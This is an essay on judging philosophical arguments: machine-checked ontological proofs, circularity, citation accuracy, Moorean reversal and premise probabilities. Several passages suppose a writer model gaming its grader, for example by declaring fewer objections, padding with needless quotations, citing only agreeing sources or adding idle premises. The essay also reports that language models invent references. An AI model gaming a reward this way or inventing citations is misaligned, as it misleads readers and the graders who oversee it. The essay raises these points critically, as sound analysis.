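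Scott's axioms also imply that everything true is necessarily true, a consequence few people want. Logicians call it modal collapse. Suppose it rained in Princeton this morning. Then a God-like being has the property of being such that it rained in Princeton this morning. Being God-like is an essence of that being, so it necessarily implies every property the being has, including this one. There is a God-like being in every possible world, so in every possible world it rained in Princeton this morning. The same reasoning works for any truth. Howard Sobel pointed this out without a prover, and the provers later confirmed it.

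Many readers see modal collapse as a good reason to reject an axiom. Benzmüller and Scott think Gödel probably saw it as a desirable result, and some philosophers instead blame the logic for allowing properties like "being such that it rained". They can all accept the proof and still disagree about what to give up.

### The 2026 checks

Anderson's and Fitting's versions of the argument avoid modal collapse, which raises the question of what causes it. Gödel's positive properties form an ultrafilter, roughly a collection that contains exactly one of each property and its negation, together with everything its members jointly imply. Odifreddi and Gomes claimed in 2026 that modal collapse is built into any argument that gives positive properties this structure and makes God the source of it. Benzmüller's *Demodalising Gödel's God?* (2026) refutes this claim with a countermodel that has two possible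 worlds and one being, who exists in both. In each world, the positive properties are exactly the ones this being has there. They form an ultrafilter, and the being is God-like and exists necessarily. A sentence that is true only in the second world is true there without being necessary, so modal collapse fails.

In this model, "being such that the sentence is true" is positive in the second world but not in the first, which violates the axiom that positive properties are necessarily positive. The collapse comes from that axiom, not from the ultrafilter. Odifreddi and Gomes could reply that the axiom is part of the structure they had in mind, and Benzmüller acknowledges that this is the point of disagreement.

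Benzmüller also moved the whole 2025 study from Isabelle to Lean. A comparison program found all 548 pairs of statements identical, and he proved every named result again in Lean. For a proof assistant's error to let a false result through, the same error would now have to occur in both systems. Lean also lists the axioms each proof uses, so a grader can see exactly what a conclusion depends on.

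The 2025 study left three questions open, mainly about whether parts of the argument survive in a modal logic without the principle that whatever is true is necessarily possible. Benzmüller (2026), in *Proofs Without Nominals*, shows that they do, with proofs in both systems. His first proofs relied on the conjunction axiom for any number of properties, including none. He assumed that some world had no God-like being and constructed a collection of properties that is empty in exactly such worlds. The conjunction of these properties amounts to "there is no God-like being". An empty collection contains no non-positive properties, so the axiom makes the absence of a God-like being positive. Not being God-like is then positive too, but so is being God-like. This is a contradiction, so every world has a God-like being.

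Isabelle and Lean accepted this, but Benzmüller thought it too trivial to convince anyone. He restricted the axiom to conjunctions of at least two different properties and obtained the same answers. In one variant, though, the restriction made a God-like being impossible until he also changed a definition. Neither program can determine whether "any number" includes zero, because that depends on how to read Gödel and what to believe.

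Isabelle and Lean represent modal logic inside a richer logic, so a proof can use expressions that the modal logic doesn't have, such as names for particular worlds. Benzmüller wrote programs to detect this, with help from the AI model Claude, and reports that everything the 2025 study proved can be proved without such expressions. The programs have needed corrections. Björn Lindheim, working with AI agents, produced a proof that used a name for a world, and both programs passed it.

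None of this work settles whether the axioms are true. In the provers, "positive" is a symbol with no meaning attached. Benzmüller and Scott restated the axioms for negative properties and proved in the same way that an "Evil-like" being necessarily exists. This being has the same properties as Gödel's God-like being, under the opposite label. They say it is still controversial whether Gödel's axioms are convincing and whether they capture the idea of God he was aiming for.

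### When a valid argument begs the question

Anyone who accepts all the premises of a valid argument is committed to its conclusion. That isn't enough to make the argument circular, since every valid argument would then be circular. An argument is circular when a premise begs the question, which means it assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. It is hard to tell when a premise does this, because comparing sentences won't catch a conclusion that has been reworded as a premise.

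One possible test for circularity is whether the conclusion and the other premises together imply the suspect premise. If they do, the suspect premise and the conclusion are equivalent for anyone who accepts the other premises. B4, the bridging premise in Singer's argument, fails this test. The toaster argument passes, because toasters could be gold time-travel devices without every gold thing being a time-travel device.

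But the test also rejects good arguments, such as "If it is raining, the match is off; it is raining; so the match is off." In standard logic, once we grant that it is raining, the first premise is true exactly when the match is off, so it fails the test just as B4 does. Yet someone could know the league's rule about rain before looking out of the window. A writer can also easily evade the test by adding "and copper conducts electricity" to the suspect premise, because the conclusion then no longer implies it.

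The same difficulty arises with Anselm's ontological argument, from the 11th century. Anselm defines God as that than which nothing greater can be conceived. If such a thing existed only in the mind, we could conceive of something greater, namely one that also exists in reality. Since nothing greater is conceivable, it must exist in reality. The Stanford philosophers Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta gave this argument to the theorem prover Prover9. Communications of the ACM reported that Prover9 confirmed the argument was valid and showed that the argument needed far fewer premises than they had used.

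The shortened version of Anselm's argument has one main premise, roughly that if the greatest conceivable thing doesn't exist, then something greater than it can be conceived. By definition nothing greater can be conceived, so the premise is true exactly when the greatest conceivable thing exists, which is the conclusion. A critic can fairly ask why anyone who doubts the conclusion should grant the premise. A defender can answer that Anselm gives a separate reason for the premise, which is that existing in reality is greater than existing only in the mind. Someone could accept that reason before having any opinion about God.

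In *A Mechanically Assisted Examination of Vacuity and Question Begging*, Rushby proposed three related criteria for when a premise in a fully formal proof begs the question. At least one of them applied to every formalization of Anselm's argument he examined. He also found that all these formalizations lead to versions in which the phrase "than which there is no greater" has no particular meaning. This leaves them open to an objection from Anselm's contemporary Gaunilo, that the same reasoning would prove the existence of a perfect island. The second finding seems more damaging because it doesn't depend on how anyone defines question-begging. Rushby (2017), in *A Mechanically Assisted Examination of Begging the Question in Anselm's Ontological Argument*, left readers to decide whether it matters that a premise meets the criteria.

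People disagree about whether an argument is circular when its premise is equivalent to its conclusion. A modern version of the ontological argument starts from the premise that it is possible that a maximally great being exists necessarily. In the modal logic that such arguments usually assume, this is equivalent to saying that the being does exist necessarily. Reasonable Faith, a website that defends Christian belief, holds in *Does the Ontological Argument Beg the Question* that the equivalence only shows that the argument is valid. People typically believe the premise first and discover what it implies afterwards. Rushby (2020), in *Mechanized Analysis of Anselm's Modal Ontological Argument*, concluded that a related argument of Anselm's is trivial once one takes the modal axioms into account.

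The two sides can agree that the premise is equivalent to the conclusion. They disagree about whether a reader has a reason to accept the premise independent of the conclusion, and that can differ from reader to reader. The reason in this case looks weak, because an atheist can start from the equally modest claim that there might be no such being and use the same logic to prove that there is none. A program can flag premises that are equivalent to the conclusion, but the grader then has to judge the reasons offered for them, which is part of judging plausibility.

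### Arguments that don't aim at validity

Many good arguments fail the validity test because they are meant only to make their conclusions likely. Suppose two manuscripts contain the same unusual spelling mistakes, and a historian infers that one scribe copied from the other. This argument to the best explanation has an obvious countermodel, in which both scribes copied a lost third manuscript, but it may still be good. Generalising from a sample and reasoning by analogy always leave room for countermodels too. A grader who marks only validity will give zero to both strong and weak arguments of these kinds.

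The grader can ask questions suited to the kind of argument. Did the historian consider a common source? Is the sample large enough, and is it typical? Do the two cases in an analogy differ in some way that matters? The grader can fairly easily check whether the writer answered these questions, but needs judgement to decide whether the answers are any good.

*Beyond Natural Language* (He and Liu, 2026) turns this idea into a formal language called LARA, in which authors declare their claims, evidence, inferences and known objections. Each type of non-deductive inference comes with mandatory questions, and the checker rejects any argument that leaves one unanswered. It then accepts the arguments that have no objections against them, marks any argument they attack as defeated, and accepts further arguments once all their attackers are defeated. Finally, it labels each claim as justified, defeated,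 contested (no argument for it is accepted, but at least one remains undecided) or a gap (nobody has supplied a complete argument for it).

In one example, He and Liu distinguish checking a piece of support from accepting the claim it is meant to support. A new method scores 0.74 for accuracy against a baseline of 0.71, and the author claims that it is better. The rules require evidence that the result holds on other data. In the first run, the author has none, so the claim is a gap. In the second, the author supplies such evidence but also declares that the effect vanished in another experiment under different conditions, and this objection defeats the claim. The statement that 0.71 is less than 0.74 stays justified in both runs.

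They also encoded a debate in the philosophy of mathematics. It contains no measurements, and all its premises are assumptions or positions attributed to someone. The checker left the opposing arguments contested, as it does with any two arguments that only attack each other. For example, Singer's argument that distance doesn't matter and an argument that we owe more to people near us would both be contested if each counted as an objection to the other. A third argument that defeated the opposing one would reinstate Singer's.

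"Contested" is a sensible result when the checker has no grounds for choosing. But the checker uses only declared objections, so an author who leaves out the strongest one can get "justified" instead. He and Liu say that a status describes only the declared case and doesn't establish that the claim is true. If developers rewarded a writer model for justified claims and let it list its own objections, it could raise its score by listing fewer. Someone else would therefore have to supply the objections.

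## Checking quotations and attributed views

Philosophers usually argue with somebody, so their essays are full of reports of what other people think. A critic might write that Singer wants us to give until we are as poor as the refugees, and then attack that view. If Singer doesn't hold it, the attack can be valid and consistent and still tell us nothing about his argument. People who disagree about famine relief can check such a report together by asking four questions, which get steadily harder:

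1. Does the cited source exist?
2. Does it contain the quoted words?
3. Does the passage support the claim that cites it?
4. Is the reading fair to the author's view as a whole?

A program can usually check whether a source exists and whether it contains the quoted words. A reader has to judge whether a passage supports a claim, though careful readers mostly agree. Whether an attribution is fair to the author often depends on interpretation, and careful readers can disagree about that for good reasons.

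### Does the source exist?

Graders could once assume that a cited work existed, but language models often produce references to works that nobody wrote. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen models for lists of references in forty areas of computer science. A program then searched databases and the web for each title and rejected any reference without a close match. It rejected about half of the roughly 332,000 references, with rates ranging from 14% for DeepSeek's model to 95% for Tencent's. Letting the models search online made no consistent difference. The newest of these models came out in September 2025, so current ones may do better, and results may differ when models cite sources while writing an essay rather than list references on request.

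The program was very accurate on these lists. The researchers checked 400 of its rejections by hand, and 392 were correct. It was much less accurate on published work, where it flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million references from AI and security conferences. Sixteen assistants spent about a month checking the flagged references and confirmed only 739 as invalid. Of the 2,530, more than half were real works that the program had failed to match, and the remaining false alarms were things like websites. Invented references are rare in published papers, so even a very low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. A grader should therefore treat a failed search as a reason to look further.

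Asking a language model instead worked badly. The same thirteen models, with online search, judged 100 references from the published papers, half of them invalid. Their average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The best model reached 56% by rejecting almost everything. The invalid references had already got past authors and reviewers, so they may have been unusually hard to spot. *CiteAudit* (2026) found a similar trade-off with 3,586 real and 2,500 invented references. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught the most fakes but also rejected many genuine references.

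Even checking whether a cited work exists can require judgment, because someone has to decide how many details can be wrong before a reference no longer points to the work. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 30 invented references in computing-education papers, including one with a real title and the right venue but entirely the wrong authors. Xu and colleagues' program matches only titles, so it would accept that reference. It also flagged a real paper because the citation gave a much shorter version of its title.

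In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from four archives to estimate how common invented references have become. Typing errors and gaps in the databases also leave some references unmatched, so the researchers measured how much the unmatched share had risen since language models came into wide use. By August 2025 it had risen by 1.91 percentage points on SSRN, an archive for the social sciences, law and the humanities, and by between 0.21 and 0.39 points on the other three. The paper gives no separate figure for philosophy.

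Applied ethics offers at least anecdotal evidence of faulty citations. The philosophy blog Leiter Reports, in *Journal of Medical Ethics retracts article with fake AI-generated references* (2026), credits an article in the journal *Bioethics* with exposing the fraud. The Prindle Institute (2026) describes a complaint, perhaps about the same article, that a medical-ethics commentary contained both fabricated citations and real references that didn't support its claims. Searching for the cited titles would catch only the fabricated citations.

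### Singer, quoted and misquoted

On page 231 of his article, Singer states his moderate principle as a duty to prevent very bad things when we can do so "without thereby sacrificing anything morally significant". On page 235 he repeats the principle but writes "anything else morally significant". An essay that cites page 235 for the first wording misquotes him by omitting "else", which hardly matters. A program that counts differing words would score this error the same as the web copy's omission of "not", even though that omission changes what the principle requires.

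The program also needs a clean text to search. In the machine-read text of one scanned copy of the article, "£5" appears as "?5" and once as "Q5", and a line break splits "sacrificing" in two. Any of these errors could make a search miss an accurate quotation. *AtomCite* (2026) tested models on checking claims against cited pages and found that they did better with an image of the page than with machine-read text alone.

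Finding a quoted sentence in a text doesn't show that the author believes it. The sentence "I have no obligation to give more than £5" is in Singer's article, but as the conclusion of an argument he rejects. Similar mistakes about an author's view occur in published research. *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?* (Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield, 2025) describes a study of papers that cited a commentary on a scale for rating medical studies. Of the indirect reports of the commentary in these papers, 98% presented it as supporting the use of the scale, though it opposed it.

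Paraphrases can go wrong by dropping a qualification. The Daily Princetonian (2021) summarised Singer as saying that people should donate if they can do so without "significantly damaging" their own livelihood or other people's well-being. Singer's exception is broader and covers anything morally significant. Suppose I could donate only by breaking a promise to a friend, who would barely notice. Neither my livelihood nor anyone's well-being would suffer much, so under the newspaper's version I should donate. Under Singer's moderate version I might not have to, because breaking a promise is arguably morally significant even when it does little harm.

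The newspaper's summary may be good enough to introduce the article to students. But if an essay used it to argue that Singer tells us to break promises for charity, the argument would depend on exactly the part that the summary left out. To decide whether a passage supports a claim, a grader therefore has to know how the essay uses the claim.

### A straw man made of accurate quotations

A straw man is a distorted version of a view, usually a more extreme one, that a critic attacks in place of the real one. It doesn't need a single misquotation. For example:

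> Singer says we should be "working full time to relieve great suffering". He would reduce us to "very near the material circumstances of a Bengali refugee" and let the consumer society "slow down and perhaps disappear entirely". These demands are absurd, so we have no duty to give to famine relief.

Every quotation is exact and supports its sentence fairly well, but the critic leaves out several of Singer's qualifications. Singer allows that overwork could make us less effective. He also says there must be a limit to how far we should slow the economy, since a much poorer country might end up giving less. Most importantly, he says his argument needs only the moderate principle, which may not require us to become as poor as refugees. Showing that the strong principle is absurd therefore doesn't show that we have no duty to give.

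The critic has a partial defence, because Singer also writes that the strong version "seems to me to be the correct one". It is fair to report that he believes it and to attack him for it, but not to suggest that his case for famine relief depends on it. Two accurate summaries of the article differ on the same point. Giving What We Can presents the strong version as the core argument, while the article's abstract mentions only sacrifices of "anything morally significant". Someone who read only the first would think Singer's case needs the strong version, and someone who read only the second would not learn that he believes it.

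Quoting further pages can settle the disagreement described so far, but it can't settle how demanding the moderate principle is. Singer thinks that even this version would require enough giving to slow the consumer society and perhaps end it, which is what the third quotation in the straw man refers to. He declines to discuss whether it would also require poverty, so one reader could report that the moderate version is nearly as demanding as the strong one, and another that it is far less demanding. Both could cite page 241, and a grader would have to interpret Singer to choose between them.

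### How often sources fail to support the claims

Researchers call it a quotation error when a cited source doesn't support the author's claim, even if the author quotes no words. The best evidence comes from medicine, where Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations. They estimate that 16.9% contained errors and that 8.0% seriously misrepresented the source. The rate hasn't improved since the 1980s. In one minor error, an author wrote "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In a serious one, authors made a strong claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the condition.

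Individual studies found very different error rates, partly because they counted different things as errors. Many, for example, counted citing a review article for a finding that the review took from another source. Still, in the seven studies that measured agreement between raters, the average kappa was 0.73, so two people checking a quotation usually reached the same verdict.

Other fields have similar problems. Smith and Cumberledge (2020), in *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, checked 250 random citations and found errors in a quarter of them. The College Fix's *1 in 4 citations in leading history journals are inaccurate* reports about the same rate for historians, who work with texts and interpretations much as philosophers do.

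Wakeling and colleagues instead asked authors to judge a real citation of their own work. Of the 2,648 who replied, 16.6% disagreed that the citation was appropriate. The figure for the social sciences and humanities was 18.6%, but that group had only 156 people and the difference between fields wasn't statistically significant. Only about 2% of the authors contacted took part, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply.

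The survey also gives some idea of how much distortion authors will accept. About a quarter said the citation oversimplified their article, but 44% of these still considered it appropriate. A grader who marked down every simplification would be stricter than many of the authors. The survey provides little evidence about straw men, though, because only 28 respondents thought the citation was negative about their work. Philosophers often cite people to disagree with them, which is when the temptation to distort is strongest.

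None of these studies gives an error rate for philosophy. Knobe (2025), in *How People Cite Old Papers in Philosophy vs. Psychology*, says that philosophers are supposed to read old papers carefully and describe them accurately, while psychologists commonly cite them without having read them. This norm might make philosophy more accurate than other fields, but nobody seems to have measured how well philosophers follow it. Philosophers also tend to attribute whole positions to people, which are harder to check than a figure such as a patient count.

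Developers are trying to automate these checks. *SemanticCite* (2025) trained language models to grade how far a source supports a claim, using examples from eight academic fields. Testing such checkers requires correct labels to compare their grades with, and a cheap way to get labels is to have another program produce them. Two people audited labels of this kind for *AtomCite* and found enough mistakes to change which checker scored best. A developer who used such labels to reward a writer model could reward the mistakes too.

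### How a teacher marks it

One university's rubric for philosophy papers gives 5 of its 100 points to citations and quotations. For full marks, students must support every controversial interpretation with a quotation, give page numbers, cite the passages they paraphrase, and explain long, archaic or technical quotations in their own words. They must also avoid using quotations to support interpretations nobody disputes. One error lowers the mark to 4, and two lower it to 3.

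Under this rubric, a student needs no quotation to say that Singer thinks starvation is bad, but should quote page 235 when saying that Singer's argument needs only the moderate principle, because many readers assume otherwise. The rule against unnecessary quotations would matter even more for a language model. If each accurate quotation earned a point, the model could raise its score by quoting claims that everyone already accepts.

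Page numbers make quotations and attributed views much easier to check. According to The College Fix, the researchers who studied history journals thought it unrealistic to expect editors to verify every reference, and suggested that authors give a specific page for each claim instead.

But the straw man above could get all 5 points once the student added page numbers, because the student supports its controversial claims with exact quotations and this part of the rubric doesn't cover omissions. The student might lose marks in the separate row for stating the author's premises and conclusion clearly. To catch the omission, a marker has to know the article or read beyond the cited pages.

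### Accurate reports of weak support

An essay can accurately report a false view. Baethge and Jergas make the same point about medicine, where a correct quotation from an invalid study still leaves the reader with a doubtful claim. An essay that says Singer calls his moderate principle "surely undeniable" reports him accurately, but people do deny the principle.

Citations can make a premise look better supported than it is. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* opens with a warning from F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of the New England Journal of Medicine, that reference numbers give a text "an aura of scholarship" and may be only "the trappings of credibility".

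Suppose an essay supports a premise by writing "As Singer showed in 1972, distance makes no moral difference." The source exists, and Singer does hold this view. But he writes that he doesn't think he needs "to say much in defense" of it, and his main argument is that anyone who accepts a principle of impartiality can't discriminate against people for being far away. Someone who thinks we owe more to those near us may well reject that principle. Using "showed" presents a short conditional argument as an established result. Changing it to "argued" would make the sentence accurate, but the essay would then need to defend the premise itself.

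Singer quotes Thomas Aquinas, who held that whatever the rich have in superabundance they owe to the poor, and Aquinas in turn quotes Ambrose. This is a fair answer to the objection that nobody has ever thought as Singer does, since one exception is enough to refute it. But it is weak evidence that Singer is right, because Aquinas derives his view from a natural order set up by divine providence, which plays no part in Singer's argument.

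Checking each citation separately doesn't detect selective citation. An essay could accurately cite five philosophers who think distance is irrelevant and none who disagree, and every citation would pass. Baethge and Jergas deliberately left selective citation out of their study, so their error rates don't include it. If a writer model earned points only for accurate attribution, it could cite only philosophers who accept its premise, and readers would get a false impression of how widely philosophers accept it.

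## Judging premises and significance

An essay's quotations can be accurate, its claims consistent and its arguments valid, and a reader may still reject its conclusion by rejecting a premise. Philosophers have no agreed procedure for deciding whether the reader is right to reject that premise. Checking validity shows that the premises and the denial of the conclusion can't all be true, but not which of them is false.

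### Turning an argument round

Sceptics about knowledge sometimes argue like this:

- D1. If I know that I have hands, then I know that I'm not dreaming.
- D2. I don't know that I'm not dreaming.
- Conclusion. I don't know that I have hands.

The argument is valid, so nobody can consistently accept D1 and D2 and also claim to know that they have hands. The sceptic gives up that claim, but the English philosopher G. E. Moore refused to. He answered doubts about the external world by holding up his hands, saying "Here is one hand, and here is another", and concluding that things exist outside our minds. Someone as confident as Moore can keep D1 and reason that, since they know they have hands, they also know they aren't dreaming, so D2 is false. Someone else could keep D2 and reject D1.

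William Lycan's *Moore Against the New Skeptics* defends this way of arguing. Anyone can reverse a valid argument by denying its conclusion and rejecting a premise, so Lycan thinks a deductive proof is never more than "an invitation to compare plausibility". The reader must judge which is least plausible among the premises and the denial of the conclusion. J. M. E. McTaggart argued that time is unreal. If he meant this literally, it follows that Moore didn't have breakfast before lunch. One of McTaggart's assumptions was that being past or future is a property an event has by itself, not a relation to something else. Moore remembers his breakfast, and Lycan thinks this memory is more credible than the assumption by any reasonable standard. Moore can conclude that at least one of McTaggart's premises is false without knowing which.

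Moore made the same comparison with Bertrand Russell's sceptical arguments. He identified four assumptions behind them and agreed with three, but he was more certain that he knew the thing in front of him was a pencil than he was of any of the four. An atheist can likewise accept every inference in Scott's version of Gödel's ontological argument and conclude that one of its axioms is false.

The obvious complaint is that Moore assumes what he has to prove. Barry Stroud compares him to an apprentice detective investigating a murder in a country house. The apprentice has a list of everyone who was there, eliminates all of them except the butler, and announces that he knows the butler did it. The detective points out that the list may be incomplete. It would be absurd for the apprentice to reply, "You're wrong, because I know the butler did it."

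Lycan answers that the apprentice made a mistake anyone can recognise, since he trusted a list supplied by a suspect. A sceptic who thinks Moore made a similar mistake has to argue for that, and readers can again compare the argument's premises with the belief about hands. Stroud's own argument depends on a principle much like D1. He thinks that to know something, one must know that everything incompatible with knowing it is false. Lycan considers this too strong to accept if it means we don't know that we have hands. Moore accepted a principle of this kind and rejected the other premise, so he and Lycan disagree about which of the sceptic's premises is wrong.

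Lycan accepts that common sense can be wrong. It held that the earth stands still, and astronomers showed that it moves. But he thinks that only evidence can overturn common sense, and that no purely philosophical premise is ever as credible as Moore's belief about breakfast. This last claim is itself philosophical, and a sceptic could reply that many people grant D2 after thinking about a vivid dream, so it isn't an abstract invention. Lycan concedes that scepticism attracts people in a way that McTaggart's view of time doesn't.

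Even Moore's defenders disagree about what his reply achieves. McPherson, in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, reports that some think it gives sceptics a reason to change their minds, while others think it only helps to justify the belief of those who already accept the external world. Pryor, in *Quel est le problème de l'argument de Moore ?*, takes the second view. He argues that Moore's reasoning adds to Moore's justification but is weak at persuading opponents. If Pryor is right, a grader who measures only whether an argument changes minds will miss some good reasons.

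Readers can also reverse Singer's argument. They can say that buying a new coat isn't wrong, grant his factual claims, and infer that his principle is false. This reversal is weaker than Moore's. Two of Lycan's marks of a common-sense belief are that nearly everyone would assent to a general version of it and that denying it would suggest a psychological abnormality. People who think buying the coat is wrong seem demanding, but they don't seem psychologically abnormal. And unlike McTaggart's assumption, Singer's principle isn't obscure, and many people find it obvious when they think of the drowning child. The principle and the belief about the coat are close in plausibility, so a grader's verdict will probably depend on the grader's own moral views.

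### How far philosophers disagree

Professional philosophers should mostly agree if careful reading and training are enough to settle close comparisons. In late 2020, Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take the PhilPapers survey, and 1,785 (23%) completed it (*Philosophers on Philosophy*, 2023). The table gives the percentage who accepted or leaned toward each answer. Respondents could endorse more than one answer, and many gave other answers.

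| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| External world | It exists and we can know about it, 79.5%; idealism (reality depends on minds), 6.6%; scepticism, 5.4% |
| God | Atheism, 66.9%; theism, 18.9% |
| Free will | Compatible with determinism, 59.2%; we have it and it is incompatible with determinism, 18.8%; we have none, 11.2% |
| Eating animals | Meat and animal products are permissible, 48.0%; only animal products are, 26.5%; neither is, 18.4% |
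| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes, 39.0%; take one, 31.2% |
| Moral theory | Virtue ethics (based on good character), 37.0%; deontology (based on duties), 32.1%; consequentialism (based on outcomes), 30.6% |

Few philosophers side with the sceptic against Moore, but the profession divides into three groups of similar size over moral theory, which affects how philosophers judge premises like Singer's.

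Newcomb's problem shows how people can agree on every fact and still disagree about a premise. A very reliable predictor puts a million pounds in a closed box if it expects you to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects you to also take an open box containing a thousand pounds. Those who take both boxes point out that the money is already in place, so taking both gets them a thousand pounds more whatever the closed box contains. Those who take only the closed box point out that people who do so nearly always leave with a million. Both observations are correct, but the two sides disagree about which one a rational person should act on, and nobody has found an experiment or proof that satisfies both sides.

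Philosophers who chose to answer the survey may differ from those who didn't, and the questions come mostly from the English-language tradition. A majority can also be wrong. Bourget and Chalmers say it isn't clear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth, so they don't claim that their results are a guide to it. A grader who marked a premise as implausible because most philosophers reject it would be treating the results as such a guide.

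### Van Inwagen's ideal debate

Peter van Inwagen takes disagreement among philosophers as evidence that no philosophical argument for a substantive conclusion succeeds. In *Persistent Philosophical Disagreement*, Daly counts him and Lycan among the staunch pessimists about philosophy and quotes van Inwagen's view that metaphysics has no established facts to learn.

His conclusion depends on what counts as success. According to *Evil and Philosophical Failure*, a discussion by John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini, he rejects the standard that an argument must convert an opponent. He doubts that any argument for a substantive philosophical claim could convert someone determined to resist, however rational that person was. He asks instead whether the argument could convert an undecided audience.

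Hu's *Must a Successful Argument Convert an Ideal Audience?* describes two debaters arguing over a claim in a quiet room, with a blackboard and as much time as they need. Everyone present is as intelligent, logically skilled, honest and patient as possible. The audience consists of "ideal agnostics", who want to know whether the claim is true but have no initial leaning. An argument for the claim succeeds if its proponent could use it to convince this audience, even though the other debater raises every objection worth raising.

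According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Problem of Evil*, van Inwagen applies this standard to arguments that the suffering in the world shows there is no God. A critic can show that such an argument fails by leaving the agnostics undecided, without proving that God exists.

A successful argument in this sense can still have a false conclusion. The agnostics have no view on the question under debate, but they share the general beliefs of their time and culture, and some of those beliefs may be false. Van Inwagen accepts that an argument for infinite space might have convinced an ideal audience in the eighteenth century but might not convince one now.

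In *Are There any Successful Philosophical Arguments?* (2017), Kelly and McGrath object both to the standard and to van Inwagen's use of it. As Hu reconstructs their objection to the standard, an obviously valid argument for an important philosophical conclusion, using only premises that people generally know, would succeed if any argument does. But ideal reasoners would know the premises and would already have drawn the conclusion. That would leave no agnostics among them to convert, so van Inwagen's standard would count the argument as a failure.

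Hu replies that a perfect logician might know two things without ever thinking of them together. People know that flowers are the reproductive organs of plants and that mourners send flowers to graves, yet few have concluded that mourners send reproductive organs to graves. An argument can succeed by bringing such premises together. But Hu acknowledges the possible objection that an audience with unlimited time and patience could work through every small combination of what it knows before the debate starts. Giving the audience unlimited time only once the debate has begun rescues the standard, but it makes the ideal audience look rather arbitrary.

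Kelly and McGrath also argue that, even if the standard is right, disagreement among actual philosophers isn't a good reason to think that every argument fails it. Actual philosophers are busy, have published opinions to defend and haven't heard every reply, so they could fail to agree about an argument that would convince patient people with no stake in the answer. Fischer and Tognazzini (2007), in *Exploring Evil and Philosophical Failure*, also think the standard is too strict, though helpful.

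None of this gives a grader a usable test, because nobody can assemble the ideal audience. Hu mentions the worry that real people can't know how such an audience would react. A grader could ask a panel of real readers instead, but a writer could then win their approval through sophistry, by exploiting their impatience or existing beliefs. Confident wording may also sway them. As Ballantyne notes in *Knockdown Arguments* (2014), philosophers often write as though they had proved their conclusions, while van Inwagen and David Lewis deny that philosophy has any knockdown arguments.

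### How doubt accumulates

Graders who do agree on how probable each premise is can calculate what the argument guarantees. Call one minus a claim's probability its improbability. In a valid argument, the improbability of the conclusion is at most the sum of the improbabilities of the premises. The logician Ernest Adams built a theory of reasoning from uncertain premises on this result, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Patrick Suppes with establishing it first, in 1966. In symbols, with u for improbability, premises A₁ to Aₙ and conclusion C:

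u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + … + u(Aₙ)

Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, explains the result by comparing premises to matches in a box of length 1. Two premises with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 are represented by matches of those lengths. Together the matches measure 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7. The overlap represents the cases in which both premises are true. In a valid argument the conclusion is true in all of those cases, so its probability is at least 0.7. Each further premise can reduce the overlap by at most the probability that it is false.

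Five premises with probabilities of 0.9 each therefore guarantee only that the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.5. A lottery with ten tickets and one winner shows that it can be that low. "Ticket 1 won't win" has a probability of 0.9, and so do the same claims about tickets 2, 3, 4 and 5. Together they imply that none of the first five tickets will win, which has a probability of 0.5. With a premise for each of the ten tickets, the conclusion is that no ticket will win, which is certainly false.

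The guarantee is a minimum. If the five premises were independent, the probability that all of them are true would be 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. But independence is a further assumption about the subject matter, and Adams and Levine deliberately omit it in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* because they want to know what logic alone guarantees. The conclusion may also be probable for reasons unrelated to the argument, so a low guarantee counts against the argument but is not evidence that the conclusion is false.

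An argument with many uncertain premises can still support its conclusion well if it doesn't need them all to be true. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey in which 629 of 1,000 people say they are Democrats. Concluding that exactly 629 are Democrats requires every report to be right, while concluding that at least 600 are leaves room for some mistakes. Similarly, two separate arguments for an essay's conclusion may support it better than one long argument with the same number of premises.

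Singer's argument has four premises, counting his claim about old clothes. If a reader gives each premise a probability of 0.9, the conclusion's probability is guaranteed to be at least 0.6. A grader who averaged the four scores would record 0.9 instead, and a writer could raise that average by adding premises that are certain but that the argument doesn't need.

The arithmetic doesn't help with choosing the probabilities. Moore and the sceptic can both accept Adams's result and still assign D2 very different probabilities. Edgington also warns that degrees of belief are rarely precise, so nobody should rely on small numerical differences. Even without exact numbers, we can see that a long chain of fairly plausible premises can leave its conclusion in serious doubt.

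### The bridging premise in numbers

The same arithmetic shows what happens to the doubt when a writer adds a bridging premise. Recall the historian who infers from two manuscripts' shared spelling mistakes that one scribe copied from the other. Let P be the claim that the manuscripts share these mistakes. One is badly damaged, so P has a probability of 0.9. Let C be the claim that one scribe copied from the other. If P is true, C has a probability of 0.6, because both scribes may have copied a lost third manuscript. There are three cases:

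| Case | Probability |
|---|---|
| P is true and C is true | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 |
| P is true and C is false | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 |
| P is false | 0.10 |

The argument from P to C is invalid because P can be true while C is false, a case with a probability of 0.36. The historian then adds the premise "if P, then C", which makes the argument valid. Logicians usually treat such a sentence as a material conditional, which is false only when P is true and C is false. On that reading, the new premise has a probability of 1 − 0.36 = 0.64.

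Its premises are both true only when P and C are both true, which still has a probability of 0.54. Adams's result gives the same figure, since the improbabilities of the premises, 0.10 and 0.36, sum to 0.46, and 1 − 0.46 is 0.54. The doubt of 0.36 now concerns a premise instead of the inference. A grader who marks only validity would raise the score from zero to full marks, although the historian has learned nothing new about the manuscripts.

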